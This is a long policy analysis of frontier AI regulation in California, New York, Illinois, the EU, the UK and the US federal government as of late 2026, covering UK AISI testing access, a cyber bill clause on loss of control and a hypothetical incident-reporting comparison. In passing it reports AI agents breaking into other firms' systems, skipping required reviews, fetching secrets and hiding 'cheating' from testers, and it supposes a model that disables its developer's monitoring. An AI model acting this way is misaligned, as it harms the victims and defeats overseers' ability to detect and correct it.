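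Two federal judges ruled against New York's Climate Change Superfund Act in 2026. On 31 August one ruled for 22 other states and several industry groups, and on 23 September the other ruled for the federal government in a separate case and permanently blocked the law. Both relied on an earlier appeals court decision against New York City, which had sued oil companies for climate damage. The judges reasoned that charging companies for worldwide emissions amounts to regulating those emissions, and that states may do so across state borders only where the Clean Air Act allows it. They also found that the law intruded on foreign affairs. New York appealed both rulings on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026).

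In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for its own limits on car emissions. The first judge held that the withdrawal did not change the result for New York, because Congress had left it to the EPA to decide whether to regulate greenhouse gases as well as how. On this view, states can be barred from regulating even after a federal agency gives up its own power to do so.

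Vermont's climate superfund law was still in force in late September, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued*. A judge heard arguments about it in March. Vermont argued that paying for local damage is a traditional state responsibility, while a Justice Department lawyer called the law an "attempt to subject global energy production activity to Vermont law", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Vermont Defends Its Climate Superfund Law Against Trump Administration Lawsuit* (2026). Vermont's chances look poor because the appeals court that ruled against New York City also hears appeals from Vermont's federal courts.

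The Supreme Court could change the outlook for both states. On 5 October it heard oil companies' bid to stop a suit in which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, accuse them of deceiving the public about the dangers of fossil fuels. Several conservative justices seemed receptive to the companies, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). But Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from the case before the hearing, and a 4–4 tie among the remaining justices would let Boulder's suit go ahead. The Court had not decided by 20 November, when Andrée, Christensen and Paul (2026) discussed the case in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*.

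### Applying the record to AI

The political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict rules from a large market the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, using California's car standards as his model. Writers on AI have mostly borrowed a later version, the "Brussels effect", which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named after the EU's influence on foreign companies. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) argued that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably spread this way. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more doubtful in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (2022), partly because companies can adapt many AI systems to local rules and leave them unchanged elsewhere.

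OpenAI relied on a similar idea when it told Illinois senators that compatible state laws could set a "de facto national direction". The Trump administration rejects the role that Congress gave California in 1967. Its March 2026 framework would bar all states from regulating AI development, even as a testing ground for federal rules.

Engler's doubt applies less to frontier models than to software that screens job applicants. Carmakers can build different cars for California and Texas, but a frontier developer sells the same model in both states. Many of the leading developers are also in California. The state could therefore have at least as much influence over AI companies as over carmakers, even though only three states have frontier laws.

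The 2013 car standards required lower emissions, so engineers had to change the cars. SB 53 instead lets each company write its own rules, so even if it spread across the whole industry, the models could stay almost unchanged.

New York and Illinois adopted the thresholds and definitions in California's AI law within a year, though no federal law required them to match. Most states that copied California's car standards took longer. New York and Illinois also copied California's weak definition of a critical safety incident. The Clean Air Act requires states that adopt California's car standards to copy them exactly, and a similar rule for AI would have stopped Illinois from adding its audits. Without such a rule, states can improve AI laws as they copy them, but companies then lose some of the uniformity that makes copying tolerable to them.

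The northeastern carbon market shows the risk of relying on a particular number of states. Colorado has already rewritten its AI Act, and Utah's bill failed after the White House objected. A coalition of three states is more vulnerable to losing one than a coalition of eleven or twelve, although developers would find it hard to ignore California even if it acted alone.

There is no waiver for AI, which both helps and hurts the states. California does not need federal permission to enforce SB 53, so no federal agency has an approval that it could relabel as a rule and send to Congress for a quick vote, as the EPA did in February 2025. To displace SB 53, Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute, and both attempts in 2025 failed.

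No federal statute protects SB 53. Congress expressly allowed California to set its own car standards and other states to copy them, so a carmaker would struggle to argue that those standards burden interstate trade. An AI developer could still make that argument against SB 53, and a judge would have no statute showing that Congress wanted states to experiment.

Both New York rulings depended on the Clean Air Act, which has no equivalent for AI, so they threaten AI laws less than they might seem to. Their reasoning about foreign affairs could more easily apply to AI. The administration describes AI as a contest with China and has opened a dialogue with Beijing about it, so its lawyers could argue that frontier models are also an international problem. But SB 53 requires companies to provide documents, whereas New York sought $75 billion, partly for what companies had done abroad. The Quebec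 ruling suggests that California could exchange information about incidents with the EU's AI Office if the arrangement were voluntary.

The rulings matter more for any future federal AI law. If Congress let a federal agency decide how to regulate frontier models and barred states from adding their own rules, a later administration could stop enforcing the federal rules, and the states might still be unable to act, just as New York could not act after the EPA withdrew. This is a strong argument for a federal floor like the one Lori Trahan proposed in November 2026. The car waiver offers a compromise between that floor and a complete ban on state rules. Congress could let one state set stricter rules and let others copy them exactly, so that developers would face at most two sets of rules.

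Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois law, much as Honda and Ford backed California in 2019. But the carmakers' record suggests this support may not last. Companies want a single rule, and they may well choose a weaker federal one if Washington offers it and seems likely to stay in control. The carmakers that backed California had spent heavily on cleaner vehicles and could not recover the money by withdrawing their support. AI developers have much less invested in complying with SB 53. If the law no longer applied, a developer could stop publishing risk assessments with its next model, perhaps within months.

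The 2019 withdrawal did limited damage because a new president reversed it before the industry had gone far in another direction. Trump's current term runs until January 2029, long enough for AI developers to replace their best models several times. State AI laws can remain law until then if Congress does nothing, but rules written for the models of 2025 may be of little use by 2029. Whether states can keep updating their rules, as California has repeatedly tightened its car standards since the 1960s, therefore matters more than whether their present laws survive.

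## The United Kingdom between Washington and Brussels

No higher legislature can override the British Parliament, so a British law on frontier models would not face the main legal threats that American state laws do. Yet as of early December 2026, three years after hosting the first AI Safety Summit, Britain still has no such law. It relies on the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models before release as long as their developers agree.

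### The promised bill

UK AISI grew out of a task force that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023. Sunak argued that governments had to understand the most capable models before they could write sensible laws about them. Labour wanted to study the models and legislate at the same time. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, it promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Once in office, it promised more vaguely to look for appropriate legislation and did not name a bill.

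Britain would have had a frontier AI law before California did if Labour had passed one in its first year. But the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration the same month. By June, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which could not appear before the next session of Parliament. Broadening the bill was likely to slow it down, because a short law on safety testing would have affected a handful of companies, while almost every publisher and musician in the country had an interest in the copyright rules.

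When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, the minister pointed to UK AISI and a "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier bill either, although by then models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems.

At that autumn's Labour conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

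John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, but the law doesn't forbid the training itself. Owners have also found it hard to enforce their rights. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over training, then dropped that part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In any case, a ban on building frontier models in Britain would do little for safety when British hospitals and banks use models trained elsewhere.

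### What the institute does

Kyle renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute also kept studying loss of control over AI.

Developers give UK AISI access to models before release under voluntary agreements. The institute's scientists measure what a model can do, look for ways around its safeguards, and contribute what they learn to international standards. They cannot delay a release, but companies have reasons to cooperate because they get expert outside testing and can fix problems before customers or attackers find them.

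UK AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. That puts UK AISI's budget at about $80 million. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls UK AISI the best-funded government AI body of its kind in the world.

In a December 2025 report on trends, UK AISI said it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was taking longer as safeguards improved. Its later research is relevant to the summer's incidents because it covers what UK AISI calls cheating, in which a model does something outside its task or explicitly forbidden by the rules. According to Mondaq's summary, the research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models become more capable. If so, testers will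 also find it harder to trust their own results, because a model that hides its cheating from its developer may hide it from them too.

### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Britain seemed to have found a better approach than the EU. The Decoder's May article *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that UK AISI was the only European authority to have directly tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. The European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic but had no access to the model.

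In May the Commission could not compel anyone, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August. It depended on a company's consent, as the British authority did, but the British authority had spent nearly three years building relationships with developers and showing that it could handle their models. The comparison therefore does not show that goodwill gets a government further than a law.

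The Commission was also less prepared. It hadn't decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or another department would examine a model if it got one. OpenAI had just offered it access to a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question. He also gave no details of how officials would keep such a model secure. A developer could reasonably ask for those details, because the model can find thousands of software flaws.

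The episode is therefore stronger evidence about expertise than about the value of legislation. UK AISI's expertise did give it an advantage, and a regulator can't acquire similar expertise on the day its powers begin.

### When Washington objected

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Politico relied on a senior official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the US official defended it "because they're American companies". The administration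 wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

By then UK AISI had already gone without access to at least one model. Earlier that month its director, Henry de Zoete, had written to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided Claude Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The word "declined" may be unfair, because Anthropic was doing what the US government had asked.

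De Zoete also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The US official described the policy as covering every new frontier model, but both accounts can be true if American officials had finished with Astra before the British received it. In that case, UK AISI could still test models, but Washington would set the schedule.

Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Infosecurity Magazine and other outlets reported this as the return of access, but his statement was weak evidence for that. Gemini is Google's model, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't list the other models, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The Indian Express quotes him as "very confident" that the institute would be able to test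 the newest models. He also conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to submit it to UK AISI first. Such a law would deal with developers that preferred not to cooperate, but it would do much less against the US government, which in June used export controls to cut off every foreign national from two Anthropic models. If Britain required a company to share a model and the US ordered it not to, the company would probably obey the US order and keep the model off the British market. The EU could face the same problem with its new powers.

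A law would still help in other ways. British officials could demand documents and incident reports as well as access to models, and a company that wanted British customers would have a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington. One developer, Google DeepMind, is within easier reach because its headquarters are in London, but its American parent company would face the same pressure.

### Proposals from Parliament

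Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses, was less patient than ministers and called for new AI legislation on 14 September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the existing law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee objected that developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses are often less able to find or prevent the risks. Its 20 recommendations include duties of due diligence for developers, a statutory regulator and a ban on software that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*).

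The committee's call differed somewhat from the bill Labour had promised in 2024. Its examples were sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, unfair discipline at work and facial recognition in public places, most of which resemble the "high-risk" uses in the EU's AI Act. Duties on developers could still apply to frontier companies, and a new regulator could later address catastrophic risk.

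In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a much more drastic bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems and restrict their "precursors", the resources needed to build them. It defines the banned systems by their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", in a way that can seriously damage British security. This definition is closer to what people fear than a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. But developers can calculate training compute in advance, while there is no agreed test for whether an unfinished model would meet the bill's definition. The bill's effect would therefore depend on which precursors the government decided to restrict.

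More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel had proposed the ban in a private member's bill, which seldom becomes law without the government's help. The bill's second reading was set for November, but Burnham's list of AI measures at the end of that month did not include it.

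Sobel made a more modest proposal in May, an amendment to another bill that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems posing a "catastrophic risk". Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment, hold regular drills and, after an incident, add monitoring before they reopened. They could have challenged an order in the High Court. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs backed the plan, including Conservatives and Labour left-wingers. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the Lords in September.

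The government rejected this kill switch, arguing that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" because blocking a system at home would not stop people from developing or misusing it abroad. That is true of most frontier models, which run largely on foreign computers, but it is a weak argument against a power to stop an attack from a data centre in Britain, one of the uses ControlAI had suggested. Ministers apparently saw some merit in emergency powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in early September that they were considering ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

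Lord Tarassenko put forward three amendments in the Lords on statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The amendments addressed the weakness that the White House had exposed. Even if statutory powers could not override an American export order, access would no longer depend on each developer's agreement.

### The AI clause in the cyber bill

All these amendments were to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the only legislation before Parliament through which the government itself proposed to act on AI incidents. Ministers introduced it in November 2025 to update security rules for essential services such as energy, transport and water, not to deal with AI incidents. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says the existing rules "do not cover the whole economy". The bill adds medium and large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT,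 and "critical suppliers" that regulators choose individually. According to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), organisations under the new rules would have to notify the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a report within 72 hours.

Narayan promised on 12 October to strengthen the bill against loss of control. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the promise, as quoted in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also warned that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims.

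A week later the government tabled its amendment. The new clause would let it gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, according to Miller's *Cyber security*. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government is to consult industry before setting out the details in secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers in an act. Other amendments would let information be shared abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, which include the US. British officials could therefore pass what they learn to both Brussels and Washington.

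Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it could cover a developer anywhere in the world. If a British energy company used a foreign model, the developer might count as a critical supplier, and ministers could inspect it, make it test its models and punish it for refusing. Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, with little time for debate.

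This is possible, but it depends on several further decisions. A regulator first has to designate the company as a critical supplier. The government's examples, given in Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, are firms that provide diagnostics to the National Health Service or chemicals to water companies. An AI developer might qualify one day if its model runs part of the electricity grid, but probably should not if the grid operator only uses its chatbot to draft emails.

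If an agent escaped from an American company's test and disabled systems at a British hospital covered by the cyber rules, the hospital would have to report the attack within 24 hours. The developer would have a duty under those rules only if it had been designated, or if the new secondary legislation imposed one on developers directly. If the same agent attacked a company outside the covered sectors, such as a British equivalent of Hugging Face, perhaps neither that company nor the developer would have a duty.

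Near misses also remain largely outside the bill, although Narayan had mentioned them in October. Miller says his company, HelmGuard, found its own agents skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. Its defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident and the bill would not require HelmGuard to report it. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in a Commons debate in late November for an example of what the AI clause would capture, he said he might have to write to her.

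The clause would still give British officials a legal basis for learning how an AI incident happened, which California's officials mostly lacked after the Hugging Face attack. But as a frontier law it is a poor substitute for SB 53, let alone the EU's rules, because it deals with attacks on certain British services and doesn't require a developer to have a safety framework, test for biological risk or explain why it considers a model safe enough to release.

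### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Burnham spoke more urgently on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous "tipping point". He was worried about recursive self-improvement, which he said had "come a lot closer in recent months". UK AISI had advised him that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was not certain of this. Burnham had the institute publish its advice letter.

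Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
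3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails resemble existing law. The EU and California already require incident reports, New York will do so from January 2027, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Britain requires neither from frontier developers, so Burnham is asking other countries to accept principles he has not put into British law. 10 Downing Street says of the companies only that he has asked them to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluations.

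Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of that will go to UK AISI. The government also promised to pass the cyber bill and pointed to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled. The bill doesn't yet cover government services of that kind, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

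In September Burnham called for a "single set of global principles and standards", but Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The G20 normally works by consensus, so the US or China could block or dilute the compact's text. A weak text that both countries signed might still be useful if it committed them to exchange incident reports. UK AISI plans to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these should show whether the compact will include anything specific for developers to do.

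### Closer to which side?

British law on frontier AI is closer to US federal law than to EU law. Neither Britain nor the US federal government requires frontier developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk, and both depend on voluntary agreements to test them. Illinois has stricter rules than either. Narayan, a British minister, said in October that companies should not release systems they can't control, but Britain has no frontier AI law it could use to stop them.

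The UK government's stated aims are much closer to the European Commission's than to Washington's. It wants shared international standards and independent checks, and by the autumn of 2026 it was warning about loss of control over AI while Trump dismissed such fears. UK AISI's budget and its continued work on loss of control suggest that Britain has not followed Washington away from safety, although its refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration and the institute's change of name had suggested that it was doing so.

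Britain depends on foreign AI models, so ministers might reasonably worry that a frontier law would lead companies to delay or withhold more of them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the US, against 11% in the EU. But Britain had these delays without any frontier law, so other rules or ordinary commercial decisions must explain at least some of them. A duty to report serious incidents would also give companies little reason to hold back a model from Britain.

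The stronger defence of Britain's position is that it has a well-funded body of experts who have tested most of the leading models, which neither Washington nor Brussels can match. Their knowledge could help other governments whatever laws those governments pass. But Britain's position is less independent than it looks. In 2025 ministers delayed a law partly to stay close to Washington, and in 2026 a request from Washington apparently interrupted the testing they relied on instead.

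## The cases compared: is "the West" one actor?

Britain, the EU and the American states depend on the same few developers but ask very different things of them. The rules stood as follows in early December 2026.

| | Binding or voluntary | Compute threshold | Duty before release | Outside check | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
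| EU | Binding, with an optional Code | 10^25 | Assess and reduce risks; Code signatories also send a Model Report | Under the Code, with exceptions | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Information requests, August 2026; no fines |
| California | Binding | 10^26 | Publish a framework and a transparency report | None | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | None in SB 53 | None announced under SB 53 |
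| New York | Binding from January 2027 | 10^26 | As in California, plus registration | None | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | None | Not yet in force |
| Illinois | Binding in stages from January 2027 | 10^26 | As in California from 2028, plus registration | Yearly audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None | Not yet in force |
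| US federal government | Voluntary, apart from export controls | None; a classified test of cyber capability | None | Testing by agreement | None | None under the voluntary schemes | Export controls | June 2026, against Anthropic |
| UK | Voluntary | None | None | Testing by agreement | None | None | None | None |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and promises, including the EU's Code of Practice, six state bills and the pledges that companies made in Seoul in 2024. All nine expect a developer to write a safety framework, assess its models' risks, reduce them, and publish something about how it does so. They disagree about which models and dangers to cover, and how bad an incident has to be before it counts. (CSIS gives the Illinois reporting deadline as 15 days, which doesn't match the 72 hours in the act that Governor Pritzker signed.)

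The EU's lower threshold covers many more models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more above 10^25. The true figures are probably higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret. The three largest models came from OpenAI and xAI, yet Anthropic had already published a framework for complying with SB 53 (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025).

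### One break-in under six governments

Suppose a company that has signed the EU's Code earned $600 million in 2027 and releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 February 2028. All the laws in the table will be in force by then if nobody amends or overrides them. On 1 March the company learns that an agent running on its model has broken into another firm's servers and copied some files. Nobody told the agent to do this, and the break-in didn't hurt anyone.

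The model used 30 times the EU's compute threshold and three times the states'. The company's revenue also makes it a large developer in all three states. The EU's duties don't depend on revenue, although small companies may get simpler ways to comply.

The EU sets the earliest deadline. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 operations, a threshold the model reaches one-thirtieth of the way through training. The company then has four weeks to finish its safety framework, so for a long training run the framework could be due months before release. The Model Report is due by 1 February.

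By that date the company must also have published a framework and a transparency report for the three states, though the same documents could probably satisfy all three. It must have registered with New York and Illinois, and it will need an auditor for Illinois. The US federal government and the UK government require nothing, but both would probably ask to test the model.

After the break-in, the company's reporting duties depend mostly on whether the model also deceived its developer, for example by switching off the company's monitoring.

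| | The model hid nothing | The model deceived its developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU | First report to the AI Office by 6 March | The same |
| California | Nothing | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March* |
| New York | Nothing | Report to the Department of Financial Services by 4 March* |
| Illinois | Nothing | Report to the state by 4 March* |
| US federal government | Nothing | Nothing |
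| UK | Nothing | Nothing |

*Only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The state entries follow the reading that California officials apparently adopted after the Hugging Face attack. The exception for tests "designed to elicit" deception doesn't apply to this company, because its model was already in use.

In its first EU report, the company must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and what it intends to do. The root cause analysis can wait for the follow-up reports. The company may also have to revise its Model Report, because Samwald and colleagues list serious incidents, and even near misses, among the reasons to doubt that a model's risks are still acceptable. The company could argue that copying a few files is not a "serious" breach. But the commitment on incident reports applies regardless of where the victim is, so the company could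 have to send Brussels a report about a break-in in Texas.

A developer that had refused to sign the Code would be bound only by the Act's "undue delay" standard, not by a five-day deadline. But the Commission has warned that such developers may face more requests for information and for access to their models, as quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide to the California and EU rules for staff at AI companies.

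Missing the EU deadline could cost this company about $18 million, or 3% of its revenue, while a first violation for missing a state deadline could cost it $1 million. General laws, such as those on data breaches, might add other duties everywhere.

Frontier-model rules would therefore entitle officials in Brussels, but not US federal officials, to a report when an American model broke into an American company. Even the European report would arrive too late to stop a quick attack. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint described by IBTimes UK, so it would have ended before the EU's or New York's reporting deadline.

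### Who speaks and who makes law

The reversal claim holds up fairly well in international forums if "the West" means the United States. California can't sign a treaty on AI, and the federal government, which can, has refused to discuss global rules. The meetings have also moved away from safety. India hosted the 2026 summit as the "AI Impact Summit", and CSIS describes a general shift towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

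Western governments hold at least three positions on international AI rules. The EU signed the Paris declaration alongside China, while the US and Britain refused for different reasons. Britain now wants the G20 to agree on guardrails for AI, but Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation. A diplomat who raised loss of control would get a different response in Brussels, London and Washington.

The claim that the West dropped safety is weakest on law, because most of the West's binding rules on frontier models began in the period when it supposedly did so. When Trump took office in January 2025, no law in force in the EU or the US required a frontier developer to have a safety framework. By December 2026, the EU and California required one, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that will require one.

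These rules look alike, but CSIS doubts that the EU exported them. It thinks they developed in parallel, with many of the same people involved. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after it was vetoed, began chairing one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote California's expert report. The same companies lobbied in each place. This overlap seems to explain the resemblance between California's rules and the EU's better than European influence does. Parallel development also means that no Western government negotiated the common approach with another, so none has promised the others to keep it.

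### Who can halt a model

The EU has had the power to order a model off the market since August 2026 but has never used it. The US Commerce Department took two models offline, although it had no power written for that purpose. This counts against the reversal claim, because the US federal government, which is accused of abandoning safety, is the only one of the six governments that has stopped a frontier model.

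The legal basis was weak. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter relied on the department's powers to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to require a licence where goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used either power before to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

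The letter also treated remote access to a model as an export. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The department has since lifted the controls, so the court may have little left to decide.

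Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) classifies the measure as an export ban under international trade, which is fair because the order targeted foreigners' access, not Americans'. The episode shows that the US government can halt a model, but it is weaker evidence that the government would halt one that was dangerous in American hands.

Still, companies can no longer assume that the decision to withhold a model is theirs. In April, Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public. CSIS writes, "No authority could have compelled that decision." Two months later, the Commerce Department came close to compelling a similar decision.

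A court might also restrict a developer. The California attorney general has asked for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, though this would be a weaker restriction than stopping a release. Britain could only ask developers to accept restrictions.

### One framework for Brussels and Sacramento

Companies have begun to treat the two sets of rules as one. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May that it was publishing a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code. The document serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the company's framework under the Code.

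OpenAI wrote a document to comply with both laws, and it may be the nearest thing to a common Western policy on frontier AI. The document uses the Code's four categories of risk, but its description of severe harm uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. (It mentions only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries.) Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording, about a model that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down, with California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft.

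The text is most detailed where both laws apply. It sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Only the EU requires companies to assess harmful manipulation. The text covers that risk in a paragraph that describes OpenAI's approach as "exploratory" and sets no tiers, although the Code calls for measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI may have told the AI Office more, since the public version is a summary. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. That is enough for California, which only requires a company to describe its approach, but the Code normally requires outside evaluation.

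Some commitments apply only in Europe. OpenAI will consider updating its Model Reports every six months for models covered by the EU Act. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance there, while an American one is responsible for compliance in California. A company can therefore publish one document and still behave differently in the two places.

OpenAI has also kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. This could matter in California, where the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI relied on the Preparedness Framework. Since May, OpenAI has named a different document as its framework under California's law, so a similar failure might no longer violate it unless the company had also misled the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had warned that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a developer's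 own framework.

One company's document doesn't prove a general practice. Anthropic presented its compliance framework of December 2025 as a response to California's law alone, and repeated that it would prefer a federal law. But publishing a safety policy is common, and companies did it before the laws existed. Twenty companies had promised to publish one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so. These include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so "Western" is a poor label for the practice.

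It is much harder to tell whether any of this makes companies more careful. CSIS cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. It also cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. Those ratings mostly describe the period before the laws took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, judged it too early to assess in detail how the new rules would affect companies' practices or the risks. The break-ins that summer suggest that a company can publish a safety framework without having a secure test environment.

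### Three views of the same record

People who think the reversal claim holds argue first that only the federal government can sign treaties, control exports of advanced chips and run the country's defence. California's legislators accepted that no state can take over these roles. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a Pentagon contract that required something SB 53 forbade would override it.

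The EU makes a similar concession: signatories must send the AI Office unredacted Model Reports, except where national security laws that bind them require redactions. An American secrecy rule could therefore keep European officials from reading part of a report on a model sold in Europe. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June cut off users in both Paris and Sacramento. On this view, California and the EU regulate whatever the US federal government leaves to them.

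This is a good account of who has power, but it is less convincing about who takes safety seriously. The US federal government used some of that power in 2026 to restrict models it thought dangerous. Control over chips and treaties also doesn't reduce a developer's obligations to the AI Office after a break-in.

Others think the claim is misleading, because the leading American developers all have to comply with California and EU law whatever the president says. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a paper about what China might do, takes its American examples from California and New York. Scholars can thus look to state governments for Western ideas about dangerous AI when the federal government offers few.

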